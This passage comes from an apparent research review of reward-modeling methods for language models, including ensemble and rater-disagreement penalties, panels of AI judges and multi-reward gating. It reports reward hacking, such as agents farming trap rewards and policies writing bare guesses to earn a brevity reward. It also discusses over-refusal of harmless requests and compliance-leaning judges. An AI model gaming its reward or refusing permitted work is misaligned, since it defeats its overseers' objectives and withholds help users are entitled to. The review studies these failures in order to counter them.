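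The merged model, which does not estimate or penalize uncertainty, generally led to higher gold scores than all three ensemble rules when training activated four or six of the specialized experts at a time. This suggests that some of the benefit attributed to penalties may come from averaging out errors. Penalizing disagreement also did not improve on averaging in a separate test on helpfulness comparisons, where accuracy was 55.0% with the ensemble mean, 54.8% with the minimum and 54.6% with UWO.

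The evidence is thin because these reward models were poor. A single model reached only 44.6% accuracy on the same comparisons, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged model reached 57.6%. The 13-billion-parameter judge was also trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared their errors. Fu and Xue used human labels but did not measure how much raters disagreed on each item, so their ensembles again penalized only differences between models.

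### A discount for annotator disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does include a measure of annotator disagreement in policy training, though the annotators are simulated and the policies are not language models. Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting (UARD) gives an action the score

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

Here μ is the average value that an ensemble predicts for the action, σ_m is the standard deviation across the ensemble's members, and σ_h is the standard deviation across annotators' ratings. With Singha's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action with μ = 6 and σ_m = σ_h = 1 scores 2.

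The main test is a gridworld, where an agent moves between squares toward a goal worth 10 points. Each step subtracts 0.1. One to three trap squares give 4 points but count against the true objective, so an agent that keeps returning to a trap collects a high reward while failing at its task. σ_m comes from five value estimates and σ_h from three artificial annotators. Singha compared versions with different parts of the method.

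| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties estimated, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for ensemble spread only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0, give or take 1 |

Estimating uncertainty made little difference until the agent acted on it. Ensemble spread contributed more than annotator disagreement, but using both worked best. On a larger grid with three traps, UARD visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 4,289.5 for a standard deep Q-network. This 93.6% reduction is the paper's headline figure.

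Singha, however, programmed the simulated annotators to disagree most at the traps. Each annotator reports the true reward plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. For the third, it is 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The typical spread among the three is then about 0.61 at a trap and 0.22 elsewhere, so a large σ_h marks the squares the agent should avoid.

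The same formula would do harm if the third annotator were erratic about the goal and steady about the traps. If we count only annotator disagreement, the filter would then reduce the goal's 10 points to 6.2 and a trap's 4 points to only 3.3. The experiment shows that an agent can use disagreement that coincides with hacking, but it assumes that the two coincide.

The reported results also raise doubts about whether the agent did its task. On the larger grid, an agent that walked straight to the goal would earn about 8.2 points after the penalty for 18 steps, but UARD averaged 1.23. Singha attributes the low reward to avoiding the traps, but an agent can avoid them and still reach the goal. It can also avoid them by standing still, so avoiding them does not show that the agent did its task. Unless the reported figure is a discounted reward, the agent must often have failed to reach the goal.

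Other figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports 10 trap visits for UARD in one table and 274 in another, for the same grid size and number of episodes. It defines the alignment gap as the difference between observed and true return. UARD's observed return of 9.1 and true return of −4.0 give a gap of 13.1, but the paper reports 3.2. A gap of 13.1 is still 83% smaller than the baseline's 77.6, but the paper claims a 95.9% reduction.

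Singha also tested UARD on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, from the MuJoCo physics benchmark. In Walker2d, the returns of ordinary agents spiked to about 350, while UARD stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the level for stable walking, because a separate policy that avoided abrupt joint movements averaged 108.3, and counts returns far above that level as signs of exploitation. By this measure, a method that learns less can look better aligned, although Singha inspected policies above the threshold by hand.

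Applied to language models, the formula would also reward uncertainty when a score is negative, because dividing by uncertainty lowers positive values but raises negative ones toward zero. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so shifting them all by the same amount can reverse the ranking. Suppose response A scores 2 with a combined uncertainty of 1, and response B scores 1.5 with none. Under Singha's settings, the scores become 1 and 1.5, so B ranks higher. Subtracting 5 from both original scores changes no predicted vote, but the results become −1.5 and −3.5, so A ranks higher. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this reversal by subtracting an average reward for the request before dividing.

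### Does error grow with uncertainty?

Singha states an assumption that is implicit in most penalties. If Δ is the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward, the average size of Δ must not exceed some function f(σ_m, σ_h) that rises with both kinds of uncertainty. Large errors therefore must not occur where uncertainty is low because the models and annotators agree, since a penalty would leave those errors untouched.

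The assumption has partial support for model uncertainty. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared each response that a policy wrote during training with one from the initial policy. They called a response "supported" if every token in it could plausibly occur at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses and 58.10% of those between unsupported ones. Its margin over the 50% expected from guessing was therefore more than two-thirds smaller for unsupported responses.

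Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, which explains why errors matter more under strong optimization. Dai and colleagues therefore give unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leave the values of supported tokens unchanged. They warn that ensemble members may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar responses, so the spread of their predictions can be small even when the error is large. Gleave and Irving found only weak correlations between spread and error, which suggests a similar limit.

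None of this tests rater disagreement. A reward model may have trained on thousands of examples similar to a contested request, with raters divided on all of them. If the true reward is the raters' split, a reward model that predicts that split correctly has no error to penalize, however large σ_h is.

If the true reward is the drafters' verdict, 1 for compliance and 0 for violation, disagreement among raters and error in the score are linked almost by definition. A score of 0.6 is off by 0.4 or 0.6, while a score of 0.95 is off by only 0.05 if the raters are right. The link fails when nearly all raters misread a rule, because the error is then 0.95 even though they disagree little.

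Even where error does grow with disagreement, a penalty can move the reward in the wrong direction. Reward hacking requires the reward to be too high, but Singha's assumption concerns only the size of the error, so the developer can't tell from disagreement whether the reward is too high or too low. If the drafters consider the contested response compliant, 0.6 is already too low, and a penalty lowers it further.

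### Which failures a penalty can catch

Whether a penalty protects the policy depends on what causes the high reward and on which other responses are available.

| Failure | What the uncertainty estimate does | What a penalty can do |
|---|---|---|
| One or two ensemble members overrate a response | Spread between members rises | Limit the gain or remove it |
| Every member overrates a response | Spread stays small | Nothing |
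| A response violates the rule on one reading, and another satisfies both readings | Spread rises only if the reward model learned the readings separately | Move the policy to the response that satisfies both |
| Both available responses are equally contested | Spread rises equally for both | Nothing, because the penalties cancel |
| Nearly all raters misread the rule | Spread stays small | Nothing |
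| Training turns a correct 60–40 split into near-certain behavior | Spread may reflect the split | Change the odds only if the responses have unequal spreads |

The policy experiments support the first row, mainly in simulations. The jailbreak tests support the third row for reward models, in cases where a safe response was available and the harmful one had the wider spread. A borderline request may have no such safe response, because some raters may object to a refusal as much as others object to a full answer.

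The rows also require different training data. An ensemble trained on pooled labels can address the first failure but will often miss the third. A distributional model, or a set of reward models that keeps readings separate, can address the third but may be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. A developer who wants protection from both would need both estimates and have to choose a weight for each. UARD has such weights, α and β, but Singha set them equal throughout and tested them only with disagreement placed at the traps. None of the experiments here trained a language model with a penalty on measured disagreement among people, so they provide no basis for choosing the weight on rater disagreement.

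## Does disagreement among AI judges give the same protection?

Measuring disagreement among people takes several human verdicts on each response, and policy training produces far too many responses for that, so developers use language models as judges. An AI judge is given the request, the response and either the whole specification or a rubric (a list of criteria), and it returns a verdict. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) trained models at Apple in runs of 300 steps, with 1,536 responses per step. A judge marked every response on 5 to 17 criteria, for a total of 2.3 to 7.8 million verdicts per run.

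At that price, a developer could probably also afford a panel of AI judges. The developer can ask one model repeatedly, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec evaluation, or ask several models. Repeated ratings show only how much one model's verdicts vary by chance, so a panel of different models is a closer substitute for a group of human raters. It could replace them if the models disagreed where people disagree and rarely made the same mistakes as each other.

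### Three judges, one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much AI judges agree about a published specification. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each read the complete Model Spec with a request and a response, reasoned about possible violations, and called the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers grouped the last two verdicts as "problematic".

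| Pair of judges | Same verdict on 5,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Agreement among the three judges was moderate after correcting for chance, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three pairs of judges agrees, so these figures imply that the panel split on about 42% of the responses.

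Many of the splits look like disputes human raters might have. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 judged the outline compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude judged that leaving out established theories sacrifices accuracy. In another, a model refused to retell a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal as a conscientious employee's pushback, while Claude judged it wrong because the specification lets users transform their own material. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the specification and few to judges overlooking something.

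A developer can therefore use a panel to find unclear clauses. However, the study collected no human verdicts on the same responses, so it does not show whether people would disagree on the same 42%. The study's requests were designed to be hard, so the judges would probably disagree less often on everyday ones. The judges also date from 2025, and newer models may agree more, but that would improve the panel only if they agreed because they were right.

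The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the choice of judges. On the requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, a majority of judges found all five answers problematic 9.7% of the time. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%. A worst-case rule would therefore penalize every answer on about half of these requests, and an equal penalty on every answer doesn't change the policy.

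### A lean toward complying

An AI judge can also be decisive where people are divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, whose *Diverging Preferences* supplied the evidence on human disagreement, ran a widely used judge prompt on the same two datasets. The prompt allows ties, and the table shows how often the judge named a winner instead.

| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
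| Mostly called the pair a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge identified many pairs of similar quality, but on MultiPref it was as decisive about pairs where raters disagreed as about pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2 it was somewhat less decisive about pairs where raters disagreed in general, but not about those where they disagreed most sharply.

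The judge's choices also followed a pattern on pairs that had divided human raters. When one response complied and the other refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, it favored refusals that suggested professional help (77% to 12%) and even those that criticized the user's request (65% to 25%). It chose plain statements of inability 22% of the time and the other refusal 71%. On ambiguous requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and requests for clarification averaged 6.94.

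The preference for compliance was even stronger on WildBench, the benchmark of real conversations. The researchers identified 21 of its requests as disputes over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's own judge preferred the complying response every time.

A consistent bias in the judges' scores pushes training in one direction. If all the judges share the bias, a variance penalty cannot counter it, just as it cannot counter errors common to a whole ensemble. If every judge adds half a point for complying, the policy gets an extra half point for complying and no added penalty.

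The effect on the policy could be large. If a reward model learned the 68-to-18 preference as a general rule, leaving ties aside, the reward gap in favor of complying would be ln(68/18), or 1.33. At β = 0.1, and with a reference policy equally likely to give either response, training would make the complying response about 590,000 times as likely as the refusal, compared with 58 times for the six-to-four human vote. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 68% and 18% describe many different requests and a real reward model would also learn when to refuse.

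Whether the lean is an error depends on the specification. The MultiPref raters had no specification to apply, and a developer whose rules favor full answers might want the lean. These results also come from single judges. If the members of a panel leaned in opposite directions, their disagreement would reveal the problem, so a developer needs to know how similar the judges' errors are.

### How many judges a panel is worth

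For K judges whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, Afrin and Shihab's formula for the variance of the average error can be written as

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Adding judges shrinks only the term containing K, so the variance never falls below ρσ². By the same formula, K judges reduce the variance as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges would, and that number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 judges | Worth of 9 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Limit |
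|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 by the formula. Their own panel of four reward models from three families was worth about 1.5 votes. Using judges from different companies therefore adds less independence than their number suggests.

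The 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured each judge's error against a reward model outside the panel, and that model's own mistakes look like errors the whole panel shares. In theory, adding a second reference with independent mistakes removes the distortion. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one noisy reference gave estimates as high as 1.63, while two together gave 0.62.

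Suitable references are hard to find. Two reward models from different families agreed moderately about answers to school math problems, with a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Judging borderline compliance is more like judging answers to the open-ended prompts, because there is no answer key.

Afrin and Shihab also limit how much quality a search can lose by trusting the panel. If it picks the highest-scoring of n candidates and the panel's average error is normal with variance v, the pick falls short of the truly best candidate by at most

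2 · √(2v · ln n)

on average. Four judges worth 1.5, each with an error variance of 1, give v = 0.67. With 32 candidates the limit is then 4.3. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 32 candidates is only about 2.1 above the average, so this guarantee rules out very little. In their simulations the actual loss was never more than 12% of the limit.

A second guarantee from Afrin and Shihab drops the assumption of normal errors and estimates the variance from data, but it needs far more data than they had. On 80 math problems, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, while the allowance for estimation error was 0.61. They call the result valid but uninformative and say the guarantee needs about 100,000 pairs of responses.

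Their most direct test of penalties compared ways of combining five reward models on 120 math problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Taking the plain average picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems. Taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement each picked one on 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using five models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overrating of the chosen answer. That benefit came from averaging, and penalizing disagreement added no detectable gain. A larger gain could have gone unnoticed, because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

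Afrin and Shihab ran a pilot to test whether disagreement among judges helps to choose training data. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, they ran three rounds of DPO on either the prompts where the judges disagreed most or an equally large random sample. The panel's average score supplied the preference labels in both cases. Over three training seeds, a separate judge scored the policies trained on contested prompts 0.023 higher than those trained on the random sample, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The pilot is too small to show a benefit or rule one out. It also provides little evidence about penalties, because it trained policies on contested prompts, while a penalty would hold the policy back from them.

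### Seventeen criteria, one judge

RVPO, short for Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, subtracts something close to a variance penalty, but the variance lies between criteria. A single model, gpt-4o-mini, decides whether a response meets each criterion in the rubric. For each criterion j, Montero and colleagues standardize the results across the 16 responses to a request, which gives a score Z_j. They combine the M criteria into one advantage:

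A = −(1/k) · ln( (1/M) · Σ e^(−k·Z_j) ).

This is the pessimistic formula that Hahami and colleagues derived, with 1/k in place of β and criteria in place of possible rewards. So its value moves from the mean toward the minimum as k grows.

A response with standardized scores of 1, 1, 1 and −2 on four criteria has the same average as one that scores 0.25 on all of them. At k = 2, the uneven response gets −1.31 while the even one keeps 0.25, so the policy can no longer make up for a serious failure on one criterion by doing well on the others.

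That differs from disagreement about whether a response meets a criterion. Suppose two judges mark two responses for accuracy and completeness, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Response | Accuracy, judges 1 and 2 | Completeness, judges 1 and 2 | Variance between criteria | Variance between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but incomplete | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Disputed on both counts | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

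Both responses average one half. RVPO would penalize the first, even though nobody disagrees about it, but not the second. With only one judge, it can't detect that the second is disputed.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with rubrics. The table gives the average score over five training seeds, at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

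| Reward | 3B, best | 3B, end | 7B, best | 7B, end | 14B, best | 14B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the criteria (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Lowest criterion | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

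With the largest model, RVPO reached 0.254, compared with 0.207 for the mean of the criteria. These figures replace the 0.261 and 0.215 that Montero and colleagues first reported. RVPO beat a single overall score by only 0.012, less than the spread between its own runs. Its clearer advantage is that its scores fell less by the end of training, though at 7B the decline was about as small with the single overall score.

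To test RVPO with an unreliable judge, Montero and colleagues took the criterion on which a 3-billion-parameter model did worst and flipped the judge's verdicts at random half the time, which made them worthless. RVPO then gave this criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, up from 1.01. Under the minimum rule, its share rose from 0.92 to 2.10. Both rules give more weight to low scores, whether the response or the judge is at fault. HealthBench scores hardly changed, but the errors were independent from one response to the next. They did not test a judge whose errors depend on a feature of the response, such as whether it complies.

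### When the easier reward wins

Averaging several rewards can go wrong even if each one is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study a main reward that is hard to earn, such as a correct answer, and an easier one, such as brevity. In their model, the policy chooses between two ways of answering. The first always earns the easy reward and earns the main one with probability η. The second earns the easy reward with probability η and the main one with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where ρ is how often an attempt at the hard task succeeds.

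Under any rule that treats the two rewards alike, the easy way has an expected advantage of

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · c,

where c is the credit for earning just one reward. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this is only 0.09c. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update still drives the policy entirely to the easy way, whatever its starting point. If the main reward is really worth nine times as much as the easy one, the policy's true value ends at 0.19 when it could have been 0.83. The proof leaves out the drift penalty, which could stop the policy earlier.

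A variance penalty does not help, because a short wrong answer, with rewards of 0 and 1, has the same mean and variance as a long correct one, with rewards of 1 and 0.

Li and colleagues' defense, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), treats the rewards differently. It picks one reward as the anchor, and the others count only if a response earns the anchor. With a correctness reward R_P, a brevity reward R_A and a weight λ, the combined reward is

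R_P · (1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 even if it is short, a long correct one gets 0.5, and a short correct one gets 1. Li and colleagues tested this on math problems with Qwen3-4B, counting an answer as short if it had fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
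| Before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Mean of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 |

When the reward was the mean, the model learned to write just a guess. The minimum did no better. Under it, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score zero, so a lucky guess was the easiest way to earn any reward. TAG kept most of the accuracy and cut the length of answers by 44%.

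Li and colleagues choose the anchor by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least per token. A reward that is easy to exploit tends to pull the policy toward behavior it almost never showed before. Correctness met this criterion in every setting they evaluated.

All of these rewards came from programs that checked an answer, a length or a running time. A compliance judge is a less reliable anchor. If it favors full answers and the reference policy already gives them often, training on its score may change the policy very little, and the test would select a biased reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. They also leave open what to do when several rewards are equally important, as the clauses of a specification may be.

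### Teaching a judge where people split

A judge could instead learn to predict how people would vote. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a language model to label a text, explain the label and give its confidence. Part of the reward is 1 minus the difference between that confidence and the share of annotators who chose the same label. If 60% of annotators call a post offensive, a model that labels it offensive with 95% confidence gets 0.65 for this part, and one that gives 60% confidence gets the full 1. Lu and colleagues report that confidence matched human disagreement better in detecting sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, without a loss of performance.

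This kind of training would address a judge's certainty about requests that divide people, but it still needs human votes. The datasets had three to six annotators per text, too few to measure a split precisely. GPT-4o also drafted the reference explanations, and GPT-4o-mini scored the model's explanations against them, so errors common to those two models could carry over to the new judge. For a behavior specification, the judge would need the same kind of sample as a distributional reward model. A developer could hold back part of that sample to check whether the judge's stated confidence follows the raters' split.

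## What is lost when contested requests are penalized or down-weighted?

Raters disagree for several reasons, and only some of them make the reward wrong, but a penalty on disagreement lowers the reward in every case. This is the main objection to such penalties, and it applies even when a reward model predicts the raters' split perfectly.

### One split, four causes

Suppose a user asks for the highest safe daily dose of a common painkiller, and ten raters judge a full answer. Seven say it complies with the specification and three disagree. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.21. A variance penalty with λ = 1 lowers the reward to 0.49, regardless of why the three raters objected.

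| Why three raters objected | Reward the answer should get | What would serve better than a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| They judged the user's question instead of the response | 1 | Better instructions, quality checks and more labels |
| The rule bars "detailed medical advice", and they count a dose as detailed | 1 or 0, once the drafters decide | A clearer rule, then new labels |
| They understand the rule but worry more about overdoses | Depends on whose values should count | An open decision about that, or a response both sides accept |
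| They are pharmacists, and the dose is wrong | 0 | More weight on expert raters |

In the first row, the penalty lowers a reward that should be higher. In the last row, the reward is still far too high after the penalty.

The first three causes match what Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) call operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They warn that ambiguity and pluralism are often hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule usually requires choosing between values.

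Oesterling and colleagues fit a small model to each rater's past labels to tell the causes of disagreement apart without asking raters to explain their labels. They first mark which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. Each rater's model treats a text as safe unless certain concepts count against it, so a developer can compare which concepts lead different raters to object. The models predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. On human safety ratings, they helped find misread instructions and differences between demographic groups. The models show which concepts are associated with a rater's objections, but a person still has to work out why the rater objects.

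Differences between groups of raters are some evidence that disagreement is not just carelessness. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao et al., 2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement within each group was also low, with Krippendorff's α between 0.33 and 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so group membership explains only part of the spread.

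A developer who gave contested items no weight could lose most of the same dataset. Raters gave differing scores on about 85% of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, so only about 260 would remain, though this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale as disagreement. Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. Keeping every rating also supplies more training examples, which could explain some of the gain.

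### How a few raters can block a response

With yes-or-no labels, a variance penalty turns an approval share p into

p − λ · p(1 − p).

Suppose a response's score is p − λp(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who accept it and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. At λ = 1 the score equals p², so responses keep the order they had without the penalty. At λ = 2, a response that 40% of raters accept scores −0.08, while one that every rater rejects scores 0. A heavy penalty can therefore rank a response that all raters consider a violation above one they disagree about.

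Taking the minimum across raters gives each rater a veto, and a veto becomes more likely as the panel grows. If 95% of people would accept a response, five raters will all accept it 77% of the time, twenty raters 36% of the time, and a hundred raters less than 1% of the time.

A refusal can win this way because raters disagree about it less, even if none of them likes it much. Suppose nine of ten raters give a full answer 5 points and the tenth gives it 1, while all ten give a refusal 2. The full answer has the higher mean (4.6 against 2) but the lower minimum (1 against 2). At β = 0.1, and with a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, training against the minimum makes the refusal about 22,000 times as likely as the full answer. The 10% quantile has the same effect here. A variance penalty would favor the refusal only at λ above 1.8.

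The example assumes that nobody strongly objects to the refusal, but real refusals often divide raters too. If one rater also gives the refusal 1 point, perhaps because it lectures the user, then refusing and complying both have a minimum score of 1, and optimizing the minimum does not move the policy away from the reference policy. So whether a veto favors refusals depends on how strongly raters object to the particular refusal.

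Some developers may want to give every rater a veto over compliance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe "refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe" as one consistent policy for divided cases. A veto makes sense for grave and irreversible harms, but if the same rule applied to disagreements about formatting, one rater could block a response as a matter of taste.

Voting theory offers less extreme ways to protect a minority. Under a proportional veto, a group can block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters, so three raters in ten could rule out some responses but not most. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) combines a veto of this kind with a requirement that a majority approve. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of voting rules in which raising a parameter, k, strengthens minority protection and gradually lowers overall welfare. Its measure of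 protection assumes that all members of the minority rank the same options last, so it might not cover raters who dislike a full answer but disagree about the alternatives.

### Is there evidence of over-refusal?

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests) after training a language model on the minimum or a low quantile of reward across human raters, or with a penalty for variance across them. The jailbreak study of reward models found only a small loss of helpfulness accuracy, but it did not train a policy.

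Over-refusal also has causes other than such penalties. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; not the survey of the same title by Liu, Shi and Sun) reports that chat models in 2023 refused innocent questions because of single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Linux process, but that such refusals have become less prominent. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that an update on harmful prompts can also make a model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models apply safety guardrails too readily to harmless prompts about prominent identity groups.

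*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts but the same drift penalty for both. This mismatch increased over-refusal on the harmless prompts. A developer who down-weights or otherwise changes the rewards on contested requests should therefore also check how the model behaves on ordinary ones.

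Over-refusal can also be mismeasured, because AI judges can mislabel answers as refusals. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that an AI judge had labeled as refusals. By majority vote, they found that 27.2% of the responses contained a substantive answer. Researchers who relied on that judge could attribute refusals to a penalty when the model had actually answered.

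### What ordinary training does to a minority

Removing the penalty does not make the reward neutral between raters. Ordinary preference learning still ranks responses by *Borda count*, their average share of wins against the alternatives. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues starts from the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy for every response a:

Σ logistic(r_a − r_c) = Σ P(a preferred to c),

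where both sums run over the other responses c. The model's predicted wins for a response must add up to its actual wins. The left side grows with r_a, so a response with more wins needs a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response.

An example from their proofs has three options, which could be a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. The last two columns apply a variance penalty and the minimum to the same values.

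| Response | Value to raters | Mean | Borda count | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 | −6 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 2.62 | 1 |
| Refusal | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |

The full answer has the highest mean, and 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. Ordinary training still ranks the partial answer first, because 90% of raters prefer it to the refusal. Without refusals in the data, the full answer would rank first. The minimum selects the refusal, even though 90% of raters prefer the partial answer.

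A Borda count measures how often a response wins but not how strongly people prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% have high incomes, and mentioning the grant makes the response 1 point worse for each of them but 20 points better for each low-income student. The mention raises the average by 3.2 points, yet it loses the vote 80 to 20. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the trained chatbot is about a million times as likely to leave the grant out as to mention it.

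Risk aversion can correct this or make it worse, depending on how the minority would fare without the information.

| Low-income students have | Value if the grant is left out (high-income, low-income) | Value if it is mentioned (high-income, low-income) | Choice under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss to avoid | 10, −10 | 9, 10 | Mention it |
| An extra gain to make | 10, 10 | 9, 30 | Leave it out |

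In the first row, the minimum protects the students who would otherwise do badly. In the second, it spares the majority a minor annoyance but deprives the minority of a large benefit. The votes are identical in both rows, so the developer cannot tell from comparisons which situation applies. To find out, they would need ratings of each response on a scale that means the same to every rater.

If the spread of values has the same shape for every response, the Borda ranking generally matches the ranking by mean. A variance penalty is then unnecessary, and it cancels anyway because it is the same for every response.

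### Raters who misreport

Giving more weight to strong feelings also encourages raters to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. Suppose six raters prefer A to B, four prefer B to A, and all ten put a useless response C last. A's Borda count is 0.8 and B's is 0.7, leaving out comparisons of a response with itself. If three of B's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's count falls to 0.65 and B wins.

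A cautious rule can be even easier to manipulate. If the rule takes the minimum score across raters, one rater can block a response by giving it the lowest score. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that raters can manipulate two existing methods, one that maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater and one that maximizes a pessimistic estimate of average welfare. It shows that under the second method, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

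A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method can do as badly as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their proof uses a classic result about voting, which says that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

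The proposed compromise fits a separate reward for each rater, with a range of plausible values, then takes the median across raters and pessimistically uses the worst case within the resulting range. Raters gain little by misreporting when each has labeled enough varied examples, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of raters and labels grows. These results assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. The median also limits the influence of an honest minority, so it would not help the low-income students.

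Paid raters may not know or care how a developer combines their labels. Users or interest groups who want the model to behave in a particular way are more likely to skew their labels to influence it.

### Estimating who is reliable

If disagreement comes from uneven skill or attention, a developer can weight the raters and leave the requests alone. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, add a reliability term s(x) to the Bradley-Terry model, where x describes the rater:

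P(A preferred to B) = logistic(s(x) · (r_A − r_B)).

If response A's true reward is one point higher than the other response's, a rater with reliability s = 2 chooses A 88% of the time and one with s = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. At s = 0 the choice is random, and a rater with negative s tends to choose the worse response. Training alternates between updating the rewards and updating the reliabilities.

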